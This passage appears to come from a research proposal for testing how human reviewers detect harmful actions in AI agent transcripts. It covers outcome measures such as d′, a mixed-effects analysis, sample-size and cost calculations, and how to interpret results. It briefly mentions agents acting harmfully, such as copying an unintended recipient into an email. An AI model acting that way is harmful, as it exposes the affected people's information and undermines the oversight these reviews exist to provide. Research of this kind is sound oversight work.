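Ideally, harmful transcripts would also be as rare in the trial as they are in practice. Transluce found a rate of about 2% in coding sessions, but a trial at that rate would be extremely expensive. A reasonable compromise is to make 10% of the transcripts harmful without telling reviewers the rate. In visual search, rarity mostly affects people's threshold, so differences in d′ found at 10% are more likely to hold at 2% than differences in threshold.

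### What to measure

The main outcome should be d′, reported with the threshold. The researchers should also report precision (recalculated for a realistic rate of harm), minutes per transcript, and harmful cases found per hour.

Reviewers should state their confidence in each verdict. Hossain and colleagues scored confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It would be a bad result if reviewers who describe first missed as much as before but became more confident.

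For every harmful transcript, the researchers should write down the decisive fact in advance, such as "the agent copied R. Voss into the email". People who don't know the reviewer's group or verdict then check whether each description contains it. This distinguishes reviewers who missed the fact from those who noted it but dismissed it.

The analysis has to allow for the fact that some reviewers are better than others and some transcripts are harder. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each reviewer and each transcript its own random effect, an adjustment that the model estimates from the data:

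z(probability of a flag) = a + b × harmful + reviewer effect + transcript effect

Here "harmful" is 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 for a harmless one, so for a typical reviewer and transcript, a is z(F) and b is z(H) − z(F), or d′. The researchers let a and b differ between groups. Describers discriminate better if their b is higher, but have only lowered their threshold if just their a is higher. The researchers should also let b differ between reviewers, since reviewers vary in how perceptive they are as well as in how suspicious.

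The analysis should count transcripts that a reviewer didn't finish in time as passed. Excluding them could make a slow procedure look accurate by removing the longest cases. The researchers should also publish their main comparison and planned analysis before collecting data, which Hossain and colleagues didn't do.

### How many reviewers

Suppose the researchers want to detect an increase in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂ with average p, gives the number of harmful readings per group:

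n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.75 and p = 0.675, n is about 152. A "reading" is one person reviewing one harmful transcript, so two people who review the same transcript provide two readings.

The formula treats every reading as independent, but 20 readings by one careful person give less information about the procedure than 20 readings by different people. If each reviewer reads m harmful transcripts and the correlation between readings by the same reviewer is r, the researchers need to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 harmful transcripts each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises the requirement to about 296 readings, or 15 reviewers, per group.

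If 10% of the transcripts are harmful, each reviewer has to read 200. At half an hour per transcript, that takes 100 hours per reviewer and about 7,000 hours for all 75, allowing for the faster verdict-only group. At $50 an hour, the reviewers would cost $350,000. If 2% are harmful, each reviewer would have to read 1,000. Using more reviewers reduces the total hours. If each reads only ten harmful transcripts, a group needs 22 reviewers and about 220 readings of harmful transcripts.

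Even this is enough for only one comparison of hit rates. Testing all four comparisons with the usual correction for multiple tests would raise the 152 to 216, before allowing for differences between reviewers. Testing d′ takes more data than testing the hit rate, because d′ also depends on the false alarm rate, which is uncertain too.

Testing whether it matters if reviewers write the description before or after judging could require a much larger trial. Both groups would write the same description, so any difference may be small. Detecting an increase from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 readings of harmful transcripts per group, or about 2,400 if each reviewer does 20. A trial with 15 reviewers per group could plausibly show that writing helps a lot, but probably not whether the timing matters.

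The researchers could improve their chances of detecting a difference by having everyone review some transcripts without writing before the groups start their separate procedures, then adjusting the results for how well each person did. Having people switch between procedures would be riskier, since someone who has learned to list every recipient may keep looking for them even when not asked to write.

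### Results for and against

The strongest support for the rule would be a higher d′ in the description-first group than in both the equal-time and verdict-first groups. That would mean that writing helped beyond the extra time it took, and that it helped more before the verdict than after. The case would be stronger still if most of the gain came from subtle acts and the descriptions of the newly caught cases contained the decisive fact.

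If the equal-time group did just as well, the organisation should give reviewers more time and skip the writing. If the verdict-first group's final verdicts were just as good, the form would be worth keeping, but reviewers could fill it in after a first judgement. A higher hit rate with no change in d′ would mean only that describers had a lower threshold.

If describers had a lower d′ than the equal-time group, that would count against the rule. This could happen if writing made reviewers lose track of a suspicion or accept the agent's explanation. If only the policy-blind group did worse, reviewers probably need to know the policy to decide what to record.

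Failing to find a significant difference wouldn't be enough to reject the rule. In a small trial, the plausible range of effects might run from a serious loss to a large gain, as it nearly did for the joined statement in the approval experiment. Before starting, the researchers should decide how much improvement would justify the extra minutes. They could then reject the rule if the whole range fell below that figure.
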